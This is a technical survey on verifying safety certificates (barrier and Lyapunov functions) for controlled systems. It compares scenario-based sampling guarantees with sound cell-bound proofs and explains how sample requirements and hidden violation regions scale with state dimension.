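# Sampling guarantees and sound proof for safety certificates in high dimensions

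## What a safety certificate claims and two ways to check it

A safety certificate is a mathematical function that gives evidence that a machine under automatic control will never enter a dangerous condition, or that it will settle where its designers want it to. Control engineers have built such functions for robot arms, cruise control, walking robots and satellites. A valid certificate covers every run of the machine, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time. In *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, Prajna (2005) wanted certificates because the state of a physical system can take infinitely many values, so simulation alone cannot cover all its behaviours and may miss the bad ones.

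Many recent certificates are neural networks fitted to data. Fitting does not guarantee that the network is a valid certificate, so engineers have to check it afterwards. The two main ways of checking differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what a pass means.

### States, dynamics and the conditions

The state of a system, x, is a list of n numbers that describes it completely at one moment, and n is called the state dimension. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed of swing. Prajna mentions a NASA life support system with ten continuous state variables and six operating modes. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. In continuous time the rule is ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of x and u is the control input, such as a torque or a thrust. In discrete time it is x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)). A controller is a function that picks u from x.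 Once the controller is fixed, the continuous-time dynamics reduce to ẋ = f(x), and the starting state determines the whole path that follows, called the trajectory.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It assigns a number to each state, rather as energy does. Suppose the system can rest at the origin, and suppose that in some region around it

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every x other than 0,
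- V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x other than 0.

Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The classical theorem then gives asymptotic stability, meaning that trajectories starting close enough to the origin stay close and converge to it. If V̇ is only known to be at most zero, they stay close but may not converge.

A barrier certificate B proves safety. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe ones. In one of the versions that Prajna proved, the conditions are

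- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ,
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x at which B(x) = 0.

A trajectory that starts in X₀ starts with B at or below zero. B would have to rise through zero for the trajectory to reach Xᵤ, but the third condition makes B fall wherever it equals zero. No trajectory from X₀ can therefore reach Xᵤ, and proving this doesn't require computing any trajectories. Prajna also proved a converse, that under reasonable technical conditions every safe system has a barrier certificate. If a search finds no certificate under those conditions, then either the system is unsafe, the search missed a certificate, or the kind of function it allowed was too restrictive.

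When the controller has not been chosen, engineers use a control barrier function, which requires that some permitted input keep the system inside the region the function defines. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write the conditions for such a function as a single formula that begins "for all x".

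Each inequality is a premise of the theorem, and the theorem guarantees nothing if a premise is false at even one state. Prajna gives an example for a close variant of the conditions above. The state is one number that moves to the right at constant speed, ẋ = 1. It starts at −1 or below, and everything from 1 upwards is unsafe, so the system always reaches the unsafe set. The function B(x) = x³ is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Its rate of change, 3x², must be negative wherever B = 0, but it is exactly zero at x = 0, the only such state. The condition fails only there, yet the conclusion that the system is safe is false. A random draw from the line would hit that state with probability zero.

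### An example in two variables

The following system comes from Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, who had a language model propose certificates and then tried to prove them. It behaves roughly like a mass on a stiffening spring with friction:

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₁

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The starting states fill a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, the unsafe states fill a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and each input must lie between −1 and 1. The model generated the candidate controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Its barrier, with the sign flipped to match Prajna's convention, is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the boundary B = 0 is the unit circle.

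The easy conditions can each be checked in one line. The absolute value of t/(1 + t²) is never more than one half, so the inputs stay within their limits. On the starting disc, B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Every point in the unsafe disc is at least 2√2 − 1 (about 1.83) from the origin, so B is at least 2.3 there.

The condition on the rate of change needs some algebra. Since Ḃ = 2x₁ẋ₁ + 2x₂ẋ₂, substitution gives

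Ḃ = −2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the unit circle, x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, so each denominator is at most 2 and the first two terms sum to at most −(x₁² + x₂²) = −1. In absolute value, x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 and the bracket is at most 1.4, so the third term is at most 0.7. The last term is never positive. Therefore Ḃ ≤ −0.3 everywhere on the circle, and no trajectory from the starting disc reaches the unsafe disc.

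Inside the circle, the same steps show that V = x₁² + x₂² satisfies V̇ ≤ −0.3V, so V is also a Lyapunov function there and the system settles at the origin. The inequality fails far outside the circle. At (10, −1), for example, B rises at a rate of about 183. The certificate is still valid because the barrier theorem requires the inequality only on the boundary.

### Testing random states

No such algebra is available for a neural network with thousands of weights. If nobody had found it here either, an engineer could draw N points from the circle, with every angle equally likely, and compute Ḃ at each. The points have to come from the circle itself because a random point of the plane almost never lies on it, so sampling the plane would leave the condition untested.

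A single point with Ḃ ≥ 0 would settle the matter. It would be a counterexample, a state at which a condition fails, and the candidate would be out. If all N points pass, the engineer obtains a scenario guarantee, which has this form:

Pᴺ{ samples : P{ x : a condition fails at x } ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β

The guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other. The inner one, P, is over a single new draw. The chance that this draw breaks a condition is called the violation probability, and the guarantee bounds it by ε. The outer one, Pᴺ, is over the N samples already drawn. By chance, those samples may have missed a bad stretch of the circle that is larger than ε allows. If engineers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, the bound would be false in at most a fraction β of the repetitions. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) makes the same distinction,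 with the outer probability over the training trajectories and the inner one over a new trajectory.

Neither number is the probability that the certificate is valid. The conditions either hold all round the circle or they do not.

With 1,000 passes and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 0.0115, provided the samples were not used to choose the certificate. If they were, ε must be larger, by formulas that account for how the choice was made. In this example, 0.0115 of the circle is an arc of about four degrees, so we can be 99.999% confident that the stretches of fence where B fails to fall add up to no more than about four degrees. The test cannot rule out such a stretch, and a trajectory might escape through one.

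### Bounding every cell

The alternative is to cover the circle with small cells and to prove a bound on each. Take the square in which x₁ and x₂ both run from 0.6 to 0.8. Over this square each of the first two terms of Ḃ is at most −0.529, the third is at most 1.328 × 0.64 = 0.850, and the last is at most −0.244. Their sum, −0.45, is an upper bound on Ḃ for every state in the square. Twenty-eight squares of this size cover the circle, and the same arithmetic yields a negative bound on all of them, the weakest about −0.37. The verdict is

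Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x at which B(x) = 0.

The conclusion of a sound proof is exactly the premise that the barrier theorem needs, with no ε, β or distribution. Together with the theorem's other premises, it implies safety for every starting state.

For neural certificates, a program computes the bounds by propagating them through the network's layers. Vertovec and colleagues do this over a mesh of cells and split the cells whose bounds are too loose. Other tools pass the condition to an SMT solver, which searches for a counterexample and reports when none exists.

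A check of this sort is sound, meaning it never accepts a certificate whose conditions fail somewhere in the region. A check is complete if it accepts every certificate whose conditions hold, and a sound check need not be complete. If one large square, with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1, replaces the small ones, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of +1.4 on Ḃ, although Ḃ is nowhere positive in that square. The bound is loose because it combines the worst value of each term as though they all occurred at the same state. A positive bound is therefore a reason to divide the cell further, not proof of a violation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing cells works in the limit: if a certificate satisfies its conditions strictly and the bounds tighten as the cells shrink, the measured violation goes to zero. How many cells that takes is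 a separate question. A solver may also run out of time on a true statement. The only solver that could handle the rate condition in the example above reached its 30-second limit without an answer.

Random testing, by contrast, can pass an invalid certificate, though its rejections are always correct. Cao and colleagues use it only to discard bad candidates early, and state that passing it "provides no guarantee". They mean a guarantee for every state, which is the only kind the theorem can use. They separate soundness into two layers, that the conditions imply safety and that the candidate satisfies the conditions. The theorem proves the first for every candidate. Sampling and cell bounds are alternative ways to check the second.

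Some systems are random themselves, and then a further probability enters. Kong and colleagues study systems under constant random disturbance, where a valid certificate proves that the system reaches its goal without entering the unsafe set with probability at least, say, 0.95. That figure describes the disturbances. When cell bounds establish the conditions, the figure is a theorem. When random states do, it rests on conditions that may fail on a set of probability ε, and Kong and colleagues claim it only on the proviso that they hold there too. (Their notation can mislead: they write δ for the confidence parameter β and use β for a level that the certificate must reach on the unsafe set.)

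### What the samples are samples of

A scenario guarantee applies only to new samples of the same kind of object from the same distribution, and papers with nearly identical formulas sample quite different kinds of objects.

Kong and colleagues sample states, so their ε limits the share of the state space, weighted by the sampling distribution, where the certificate conditions fail. It does not limit the share of trajectories that reach those states. For example, suppose a Lyapunov condition on the unit disc fails everywhere within 0.1 of the origin. That region has one per cent of the disc's area, so only one per cent of uniformly drawn states violate the condition, but every trajectory that converges to the origin enters the region.

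Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, sample whole trajectories. They pick starting states at random, run the system for a fixed number of steps, and test the condition on the certificate's change along each trajectory. Here ε bounds the chance that a new run breaks the certificate conditions, so the chance that it enters the unsafe set is also at most ε. This guarantee is closer to what an operator wants to know, and the method requires no equations for the dynamics. But the guarantee covers only runs of that length whose starting states follow the same distribution.

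Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that samples pairs of states, each consisting of a state and its successor, and uses a known limit on how fast the functions involved can vary between states. This limit allows a check passed at the sampled states to extend to the states between them. The earlier method therefore guarantees with confidence 1 − β that every trajectory is safe, and the guarantee no longer includes ε. However, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the state dimension.

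*The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006), which gave the method its name, deals with design problems whose constraints depend on uncertain quantities. The random draws are values of those quantities rather than states, and Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe a scenario as one random instance of the uncertain parameter. For example, a designer may not know what load a robot arm will carry. The guarantee then limits the share of loads for which the design breaks its constraints. When the constraint for each load already covers every state, as it does in many linear problems, the exceptions are unusual loads rather than states where the certificate fails. An ε of 0.01 can therefore mean one per cent of states, of runs or of loads, which are very different risks.

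Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than proof, but it can require much less computation in high dimensions. A grid that divides each variable's range into ten pieces has a hundred cells for two variables and ten billion for ten. The number of random states needed for a given ε and β does not depend on the state dimension. However, sampling only limits how often the conditions fail under a chosen distribution, while the safety theorem requires them to hold everywhere. When is the sampling guarantee enough, and when is a proof necessary?

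## How many samples the scenario theorems require

A scenario guarantee requires more samples if those samples were also used to choose the certificate than if they are fresh. The size of the difference depends on how the certificate was chosen.

### Fresh samples

Suppose that a certificate is finished and that its true violation probability, which nobody knows, is above ε. Each fresh sample then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent samples all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of being misled in this way to β, an engineer needs

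(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, that is, N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For small ε, the required number of samples is close to ln(1/β)/ε. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, that is about 20,700 samples. The same number applies to a quadratic in two variables and to a network with a million weights on a system with a hundred variables, because each sample contributes only a pass or a fail.

Dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten, whereas dividing β by ten adds only about 2,300 samples at this ε. That is why papers in this field can use values of β that look needlessly small.

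The holdout check can also allow for failures. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, give the general rule, which works for a solution obtained by any method. If r of the N fresh samples fail, ε is the solution of

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing r failures or fewer when the true rate is ε. Allowing one failure raises the 20,700 to about 23,900. When the samples are states, a single failure rules the certificate out, so the allowance is useful only where some exceptions are tolerable, such as a few unusual loads.

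The samples must not have influenced the network they test. If an engineer sees a failure, retrains the network and tests it again on the same points, the formula no longer applies. Several candidates can be compared if they were all complete before the draw. With ten candidates, each gets a tenth of β, which raises the number of samples needed by 2,300.

In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) follow this pattern for a system whose equations contain unknown parameters. They draw many plausible samples of the parameters and split them into a training set and a test set. They then fit a polynomial barrier to the training set by sum-of-squares programming, a convex method that proves polynomial inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares. They accept the barrier only if it also satisfies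 its conditions for every sample in the test set.

### Convex searches

Sometimes no samples can be set aside for validation, because each one requires a flight test or a slow simulation. Under the convex scenario theorem, the samples used to choose the certificate can also support the guarantee.

Take a polynomial certificate V(x) = θ₁m₁(x) + … + θ_d m_d(x), where the m's are products of powers of the state variables and the θ's are the decision variables. At any fixed state x, both V(x) and its rate of change, Σ θⱼ∇mⱼ(x)·f(x), are linear in θ, however nonlinear the dynamics f may be. Each sampled state therefore contributes a few linear inequalities on θ, and a standard linear programme can find the best θ that satisfies them all. (A barrier condition that applies only where B = 0 is not of this kind, because changing θ moves the boundary. A stronger condition, such as Ḃ ≤ 0 throughout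 the region, restores linearity.)

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave the first explicit bound on how often the solution of such a sampled programme breaks constraints that it has not seen. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, then found the best possible one. For a convex programme with d decision variables and N sampled constraints, they proved that

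Pᴺ{ violation probability of the solution > ε } ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The right side is the holdout formula with d − 1 failures. Fitting d coefficients therefore requires the same number of samples as a holdout test that allows d − 1 failures on fresh samples.

The number of decision variables, d, matters because a convex programme has at most d support constraints, which are constraints whose removal changes the solution. In a linear programme with two decision variables, for example, the optimum normally sits at a corner where two lines cross, and removing any other line doesn't move it. Suppose we draw N + 1 samples and solve the programme with the first N. If the solution violates the last sample's constraint, adding that constraint must change the solution, so it is a support constraint of the larger programme. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be last, and at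 most d of them give support constraints, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). The state dimension n does not appear in this argument because a state only picks out a constraint, however many numbers describe it.

That gives the average violation. For the full distribution, Campi and Garatti consider problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Let F(α) be the probability that the solution computed from just d samples has a violation probability of at most α. Out of m samples, a particular group of d supports the solution if the other m − d all satisfy the constraints that the group's solution implies for them, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ for a given α. There are C(m,d) possible groups and exactly one of them is the right one, so

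C(m,d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = αᵈ. Integrating over α > ε with m = N then yields the binomial sum, with equality. For problems with fewer support constraints, the sum is still an upper bound.

Campi and Garatti's formula gives a much tighter bound than earlier work. In their example, they fit the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane, a problem with three decision variables. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives β ≈ 10⁻⁵, while the previous bound on the same probability was 48.4.

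A looser version is easier to use:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, apply the approach to a noise-cancelling controller for a system with four uncertain parameters. The three decision variables are the controller's two gains and the bound on the output variance. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they need 5,206 random versions of the system, and they find gains that keep the variance below 1.16 for all but at most one per cent of versions. They would need the same number of versions if the system had a fifth uncertain parameter.

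### How the state dimension comes back

A certificate for a larger system usually needs more coefficients. A polynomial of degree k in n variables has C(n + k, k) coefficients. The table shows the resulting sample requirements for a quartic (k = 4) at ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹.

| State dimension n | Coefficients d | Samples, simple formula | Samples, exact binomial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 71,000 | 50,800 |
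| 6 | 210 | 461,000 | 309,000 |
| 12 | 1,820 | 3.7 million | 2.09 million |

For a fixed degree, the number of samples grows polynomially with the dimension n, roughly as n⁴ here, which is far slower than the exponential growth of a grid. But the programme also has to be solved, and with one inequality per sample, 2.09 million samples and 1,820 coefficients make a table of 3.8 billion numbers. A holdout check of the same quartic still takes 20,700 samples and needs no optimisation.

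Lowering the polynomial's degree reduces the number of samples required. A quadratic in twelve variables has 91 coefficients, for which the simple formula gives about 223,000 samples. However, there may be no quadratic that satisfies the conditions.

The true maximum number of support constraints, called Helly's dimension, can also be smaller than d. Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2015), in *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence*, prove limits on this number that depend on how the random quantity enters the constraints. In one of their examples, the random quantity is a single number added to the constraint, so there is only one support constraint, however many decision variables there are. For a general polynomial certificate, the structural limit is no lower than d, because the state enters the constraints through about as many separate terms as there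 are coefficients.

### Why neural certificates need other theorems

The convex theorem does not apply to a network whose weights are all adjustable. For example, the two-neuron network V(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) can serve as a certificate for the system ẋ = −x. With weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), V(x) equals |x|, which is positive away from zero and shrinks along every nonzero trajectory. In a convex problem, the midpoint of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Here the midpoint is (0, 0), which makes V zero everywhere and therefore not a valid certificate.

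Without convexity, d no longer limits the number of support constraints. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) constructs a problem in which only the cost function is non-convex, yet the number of support constraints has no upper limit. The older alternative, Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory, covers every solution that fits the samples. In the form that Grammatico and colleagues quote, it requires (4/ε)(ξ ln(12/ε) + ln(2/β)) samples, where ξ measures how rich the family of constraints is. If ξ were 210, the formula would give about 8 million samples at the ε and β used above, compared with 309,000 for a convex problem with 210 variables. For many families ξ is hard to estimate, and it may be infinite.

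Freezing every layer of the network except the last can avoid this difficulty. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed functions, so the search is convex again, and d is the number of weights in the last layer. With 64 such weights, the simple formula gives about 169,000 samples for any n. Kong and colleagues solve a linear programme of this type. The earlier layers must be trained on other data, because the theorem does not account for fitting them to the scenario samples. The approach also fails if no combination of the frozen functions is a certificate, and a larger system may well need a wider layer.

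Another is to count the influential samples after the optimisation instead of bounding their number beforehand. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, define a support sub-sample as a group of samples from which the same procedure returns the same solution. If the user finds one with k members, the violation probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

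ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)).

This follows from the holdout bound. If k of the samples are fixed in advance, the certificate they produce does not depend on the other N − k, so those samples can test it. A certificate with a violation probability above ε passes that test with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. In practice, which samples form the support sub-sample depends on the data, so the bound has to cover every possible group. There are C(N,k) groups of size k and N possible sizes below N, so each group of size k is allotted β/(N·C(N,k)). With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a support sub-sample of 6 gives ε = 5.4 per cent, and one of 11 gives 7.7 per cent.

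Finding the group can be slow. The basic method deletes each sample in turn, solves again, and keeps the deletion if the solution stays the same, which for a network would mean N rounds of training. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, count support samples to learn the set of states that a chaotic oscillator can reach. They cover the plane with 400 cells and keep those that contain a sampled end state. From 1,000 samples they find 67 support samples, which gives ε = 0.251 at β = 10⁻⁹. With 5,000 samples ε falls to 0.078. When they tested the learned set on 46,052 additional samples, it contained about 99.997 per cent of them, so the bound was far above the real error.

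### Compression sets

Some algorithms permit a tighter sample count. A compression set is a subset of the data from which the algorithm reproduces the result it gets from the full dataset, and a support sub-sample is one example. The tighter count also requires a property called preference, which means that if the algorithm selects the compression set T from a dataset, it still selects T when some or all of the other data are removed.

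For such algorithms *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) derived a smaller ε, which depends only on N, β and the size k of the compression set. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, state it as the solution of

C(N,k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m,k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, this reduces the 5.4 per cent for six samples to about 3.1 per cent, and the 7.7 per cent for eleven to about 4.0 per cent. Paccagnan and Tirlea also give a short counting proof and construct an example, with uniformly distributed data, in which the chance of error comes as close to β as one likes. So no formula that assumes only preference can be better for every k.

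A formula can still be better for some k and worse for others. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove a bound of k/N plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√N, where the earlier margin had an extra factor of √(ln N). Their k counts the samples in the compression set and any others on which the result fails. The new margin shrinks at the same rate as the error in estimating the probability of a single fixed event, so learning from the data does not slow the estimate down. They also show that the k/N term is unavoidable at any useful confidence level, so a certificate with a compression set of 100 trajectories needs at least 100,000 trajectories to reach ε = 0.001.

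Ordinary network training does not have the preference property. Pick-to-Learn adds it by wrapping the training in a loop. It trains on a small set of samples, finds the remaining sample on which the trained network does worst, adds that sample to the set, and repeats until all the remaining samples pass. Rickard and colleagues use a version of this procedure to train a certificate.

### The algorithm of Rickard and colleagues

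Their samples are N trajectories of T steps each. For safety, the certificate V must meet the usual sign conditions on the starting and unsafe sets, and at every step of a trajectory it must satisfy

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < (1/T)(inf V over the unsafe set − sup V over the starting set).

V may rise, provided that it cannot climb from its highest value on the starting set to its lowest value on the unsafe set within T steps. A loss function measures how badly the network breaks these conditions. One part of the loss concerns the two sets and does not involve the dynamics, and the other concerns the steps along a trajectory.

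1. Start from weights that do not depend on the samples, with an empty compression set.
2. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the loss on the starting and unsafe sets is zero.
3. Find the trajectory in the compression set with the largest loss, and all the trajectories in the data whose loss is at least as large. Compute the gradient of the loss for each.
4. If one of those gradients is at a right angle to the compression set's own gradient or points against it, take a step that reduces the loss on that trajectory, and add the trajectory to the compression set. Otherwise take a step using the trajectory already in the set.
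5. Stop when the best loss so far has almost stopped changing, and return the weights and the compression set.

Step 4 keeps the set small by adding a trajectory only when it would push the weights in a direction that the current set does not. Rickard and colleagues prove that the procedure stops, that the set it returns is a compression set, and that the preference property holds. They have no proof that the weights reach even a local optimum, but the guarantee does not require this because it applies to whatever certificate the procedure produces.

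If some trajectories still break the conditions at the end, an outer loop removes the whole compression set from the data, trains again on the rest, and repeats until the loss is zero. All the removed trajectories count towards k, so a better fit means a larger ε.

Rickard and colleagues used N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵ and averaged over five repetitions. For comparison, they also ran a direct check, which counts the trajectories that violate the property and applies the holdout formula without building a certificate.

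| System and property | ε with a certificate | Failures on new trajectories | ε from the direct check | Time to build the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, reaches a goal | 0.026 | 0 | 0.011 | 4.4 hours |
| 2 variables, stays safe | 0.044 | 0 | 0.011 | 2.1 hours |
| 2 variables, reaches a goal safely | 0.035 | 0 | 0.011 | 4.1 hours |
| 8 variables, stays safe | 0.019 | not reported | 0.011 | 0.28 seconds |
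| 2 variables, some trajectories unsafe | 0.387 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 9.0 hours |

The system with eight variables has the smallest ε and by far the shortest time. Its starting and unsafe sets are easy to separate, whereas trajectories in the two-variable system approach the unsafe set before turning away. The size of the compression set depended on the difficulty of the problem, not on n. By the theorem's formula, an ε of 0.019 corresponds to one or two trajectories in that set, and an ε of 0.044 to about fourteen. In the last row, the outer loop must have removed around 300 of the 1,000 trajectories to deal with the roughly 1% that were unsafe, which explains the poor bound.

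They also compared their method with the earlier one that samples pairs of successive states. For a motor with two state variables, the earlier method used 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to conclude, with 99 per cent confidence, that every trajectory is safe. Their method used 1,000 trajectories and 0.9 seconds to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most one per cent are unsafe. On a system with four variables, the earlier method reached a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ with 10¹⁹ samples, while the new one obtained ε = 0.02039 with 1,000 trajectories.

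The figure of 1,000 also omits the points used to test the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets. These conditions must hold at every state in the sets, but the algorithm tests them only on a separate collection of points, which Rickard and colleagues assume are dense enough. If the network broke one of the conditions between the points, it would fail as a certificate for all trajectories at once, and the stated ε would be wrong. In eight dimensions, a grid with three points per axis has 6,561 points, and one with ten has a hundred million. A dense grid therefore needs more points as n grows, even though the number of trajectories is independent of n. A sound check of these two conditions would close the gap, and it would be easier than checking the whole certificate because the conditions do not involve the dynamics.

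The direct check gives a smaller ε in every row and took only seconds. It doesn't show why the system is safe, though, and Rickard and colleagues want the certificate itself as a step towards designing controllers. Even so, an engineer who can simulate more trajectories does better to hold some back for testing. If training on 2,000 trajectories yields a compression set of fourteen, the compression bound is about 0.022. Training on 1,000 and testing the finished network on the other 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.0115 if they all pass. The compression bound is most useful when there are too few trajectories to split between training and testing.

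### What the samples have to be

All these formulas assume that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which can be unknown, and that new cases come from the same distribution. Geng and Xie list both assumptions as the basis of nearly all the data-driven methods they review.

When a random-number generator picks states from a box, the assumptions hold by design, but the engineer chooses the distribution. Campi, Garatti and Prandini note that it may describe how likely each case is or only how much importance the engineer gives it. With recorded data, independence is an empirical assumption. A thousand successive states from one flight resemble each other and carry much less information than a thousand separate flights. Lefringhausen and colleagues face a similar problem because their sampler produces each set of parameters by modifying the last. They discard many draws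 between the ones they keep, which makes the kept draws nearly uncorrelated, and then assume independence.

In continuous time, recorded trajectories can also miss unsafe behavior that occurs between measurements. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* addresses this by tightening the condition on the certificate's rate of change by a margin proportional to the longest gap between measurements. Calculating the margin requires bounds on the size of the dynamics and on how fast they vary, so the method is no longer free of assumptions about the system.

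If the distribution changes after the samples are drawn, but the new one gives every set of cases at most c times its old probability, then the violation probability under the new distribution is at most cε. Without such a limit, the old samples give no bound. Geng and Xie describe a stricter formulation, the ambiguous chance constraint. It requires the bound to hold for every distribution in a chosen family and is generally harder to solve.

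## What a small violation probability leaves open in high dimensions

The number of violation-free samples needed for a given ε does not depend on the state dimension n, but the region where violations remain can be much wider when n is large. With uniform sampling, ε bounds the fraction of the sampled domain's volume that this region fills, and the same small fraction can span a much greater width in more dimensions.

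### How wide a hidden region can be

If states are drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional box with sides of length 1, a cube of width w inside the box has probability wⁿ. Suppose a certificate condition fails throughout a cube half as wide as the box. In two dimensions, the cube takes up a quarter of the box, and a handful of samples will probably include a point in it. In ten dimensions, its probability is 2⁻¹⁰, which is just under 0.001, so a certificate with this defect satisfies a guarantee of ε = 0.001.

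In n dimensions, a violating cube can be as wide as ε^(1/n) without breaking the guarantee. The middle column of the table uses ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which Kong and colleagues obtained from a million samples in two dimensions and again in ten.

| State dimension n | Widest violating cube at ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Clean samples that rule out a cube of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% of each axis | 2,000 |
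| 5 | 17% | 2 million |
| 10 | 41% | 200 billion |
| 20 | 64% | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last column works backwards from a cube of width 0.1 to the number of samples needed. Such a cube has probability 10⁻ⁿ, so ε must be smaller than that, and the holdout bound then requires about 20.7 × 10ⁿ samples at β = 10⁻⁹. At a million states per second, testing them would take two seconds in five dimensions, two and a half days in ten, and about 66 million years in twenty.

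A violating region with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ can also be a slab that crosses the whole box and is only 0.00013 thick, whatever the dimension. Every trajectory from one side of the slab to the other must pass through it.

### From most states to every state

Under extra assumptions, a limit on how often a condition fails also limits how badly it fails. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, proved the link. Write the condition as g(θ, x) ≤ 0, where θ holds the decision variables and x is the state. They assume that g is convex in θ and that moving x by a distance r changes g by at most L·r. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. They also assume that the sampler gives every ball of radius r centred in the region a probability of at least G(r), where G is strictly increasing. If θ has a violation probability of at most ε, then

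g(θ, x) ≤ h(ε) for every x, with h(ε) = L·G⁻¹(ε).

To see why, let M > 0 be the value of g at the worst state. Since g changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is positive at every state within M/L of the worst one, so all these states violate the condition. They form a ball with probability at least G(M/L). Violations have probability at most ε, so G(M/L) ≤ ε, and therefore M ≤ L·G⁻¹(ε).

An engineer who needs g ≤ 0 everywhere can therefore impose the stricter condition g ≤ −h(ε) on the samples. If the scenario guarantee holds for the stricter condition, then g ≤ 0 holds at every state. This conclusion still has confidence 1 − β, but it no longer allows for a violation probability ε.

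In their main theorem, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the optimum of the programme that covers every state exceeds the sampled optimum by at most a constant times h(ε). The constant exists only if some θ satisfies all the conditions strictly. Many barrier searches minimise the worst value of g. In any problem of this kind, such a θ always exists and the constant is 1.

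Without the margin, the sampled solution can violate the full requirement with probability one. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest number that does not exceed any d in an interval starting at 0. The right answer is 0. The sampled programme returns the smallest d in the sample, which is almost surely positive, so it fails at every sample size, even though its violation probability tends to zero as the sample grows. Optimisation moves the solution to the limit of the sampled constraints, and the sample almost surely omits d = 0, the constraint that determines the right answer.

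The dependence on n comes back through G. When draws are uniform on the unit box, balls centred at a corner have the lowest probability, because only 2⁻ⁿ of their volume lies inside the box. Hence G(r) = Vₙ(r/2)ⁿ for small r, where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With L = 1 and ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the margin h(ε) is 0.013 in two dimensions, 0.24 in five and 0.74 in ten. Keeping the margin to 0.1 at β = 10⁻⁹ requires at least 2,600 samples in two dimensions, 13 million in five and 83 trillion in ten. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues write that this exponential growth "appears to be an inherent feature" of bounding the optimum through sampled programmes.

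Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, apply the theorem to systems with unknown dynamics and random noise. In one example, three connected rooms have temperatures between 17 and 30 degrees, and a room is unsafe if it reaches 29. They fit a quadratic barrier by minimising a number K such that every sampled condition satisfies g ≤ K. Six million sampled states, each with 400 simulated successors to average out the noise, gave K = −0.46. For that many samples, ε is 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ and G⁻¹(ε) is about 0.26 degrees, so with L = 1.5 the required margin is 0.39. Since 0.46 exceeds 0.39, they conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the conditions hold at every state. The barrier theorem then gives a probability of at least 0.80 that the rooms stay safe for fifteen minutes.

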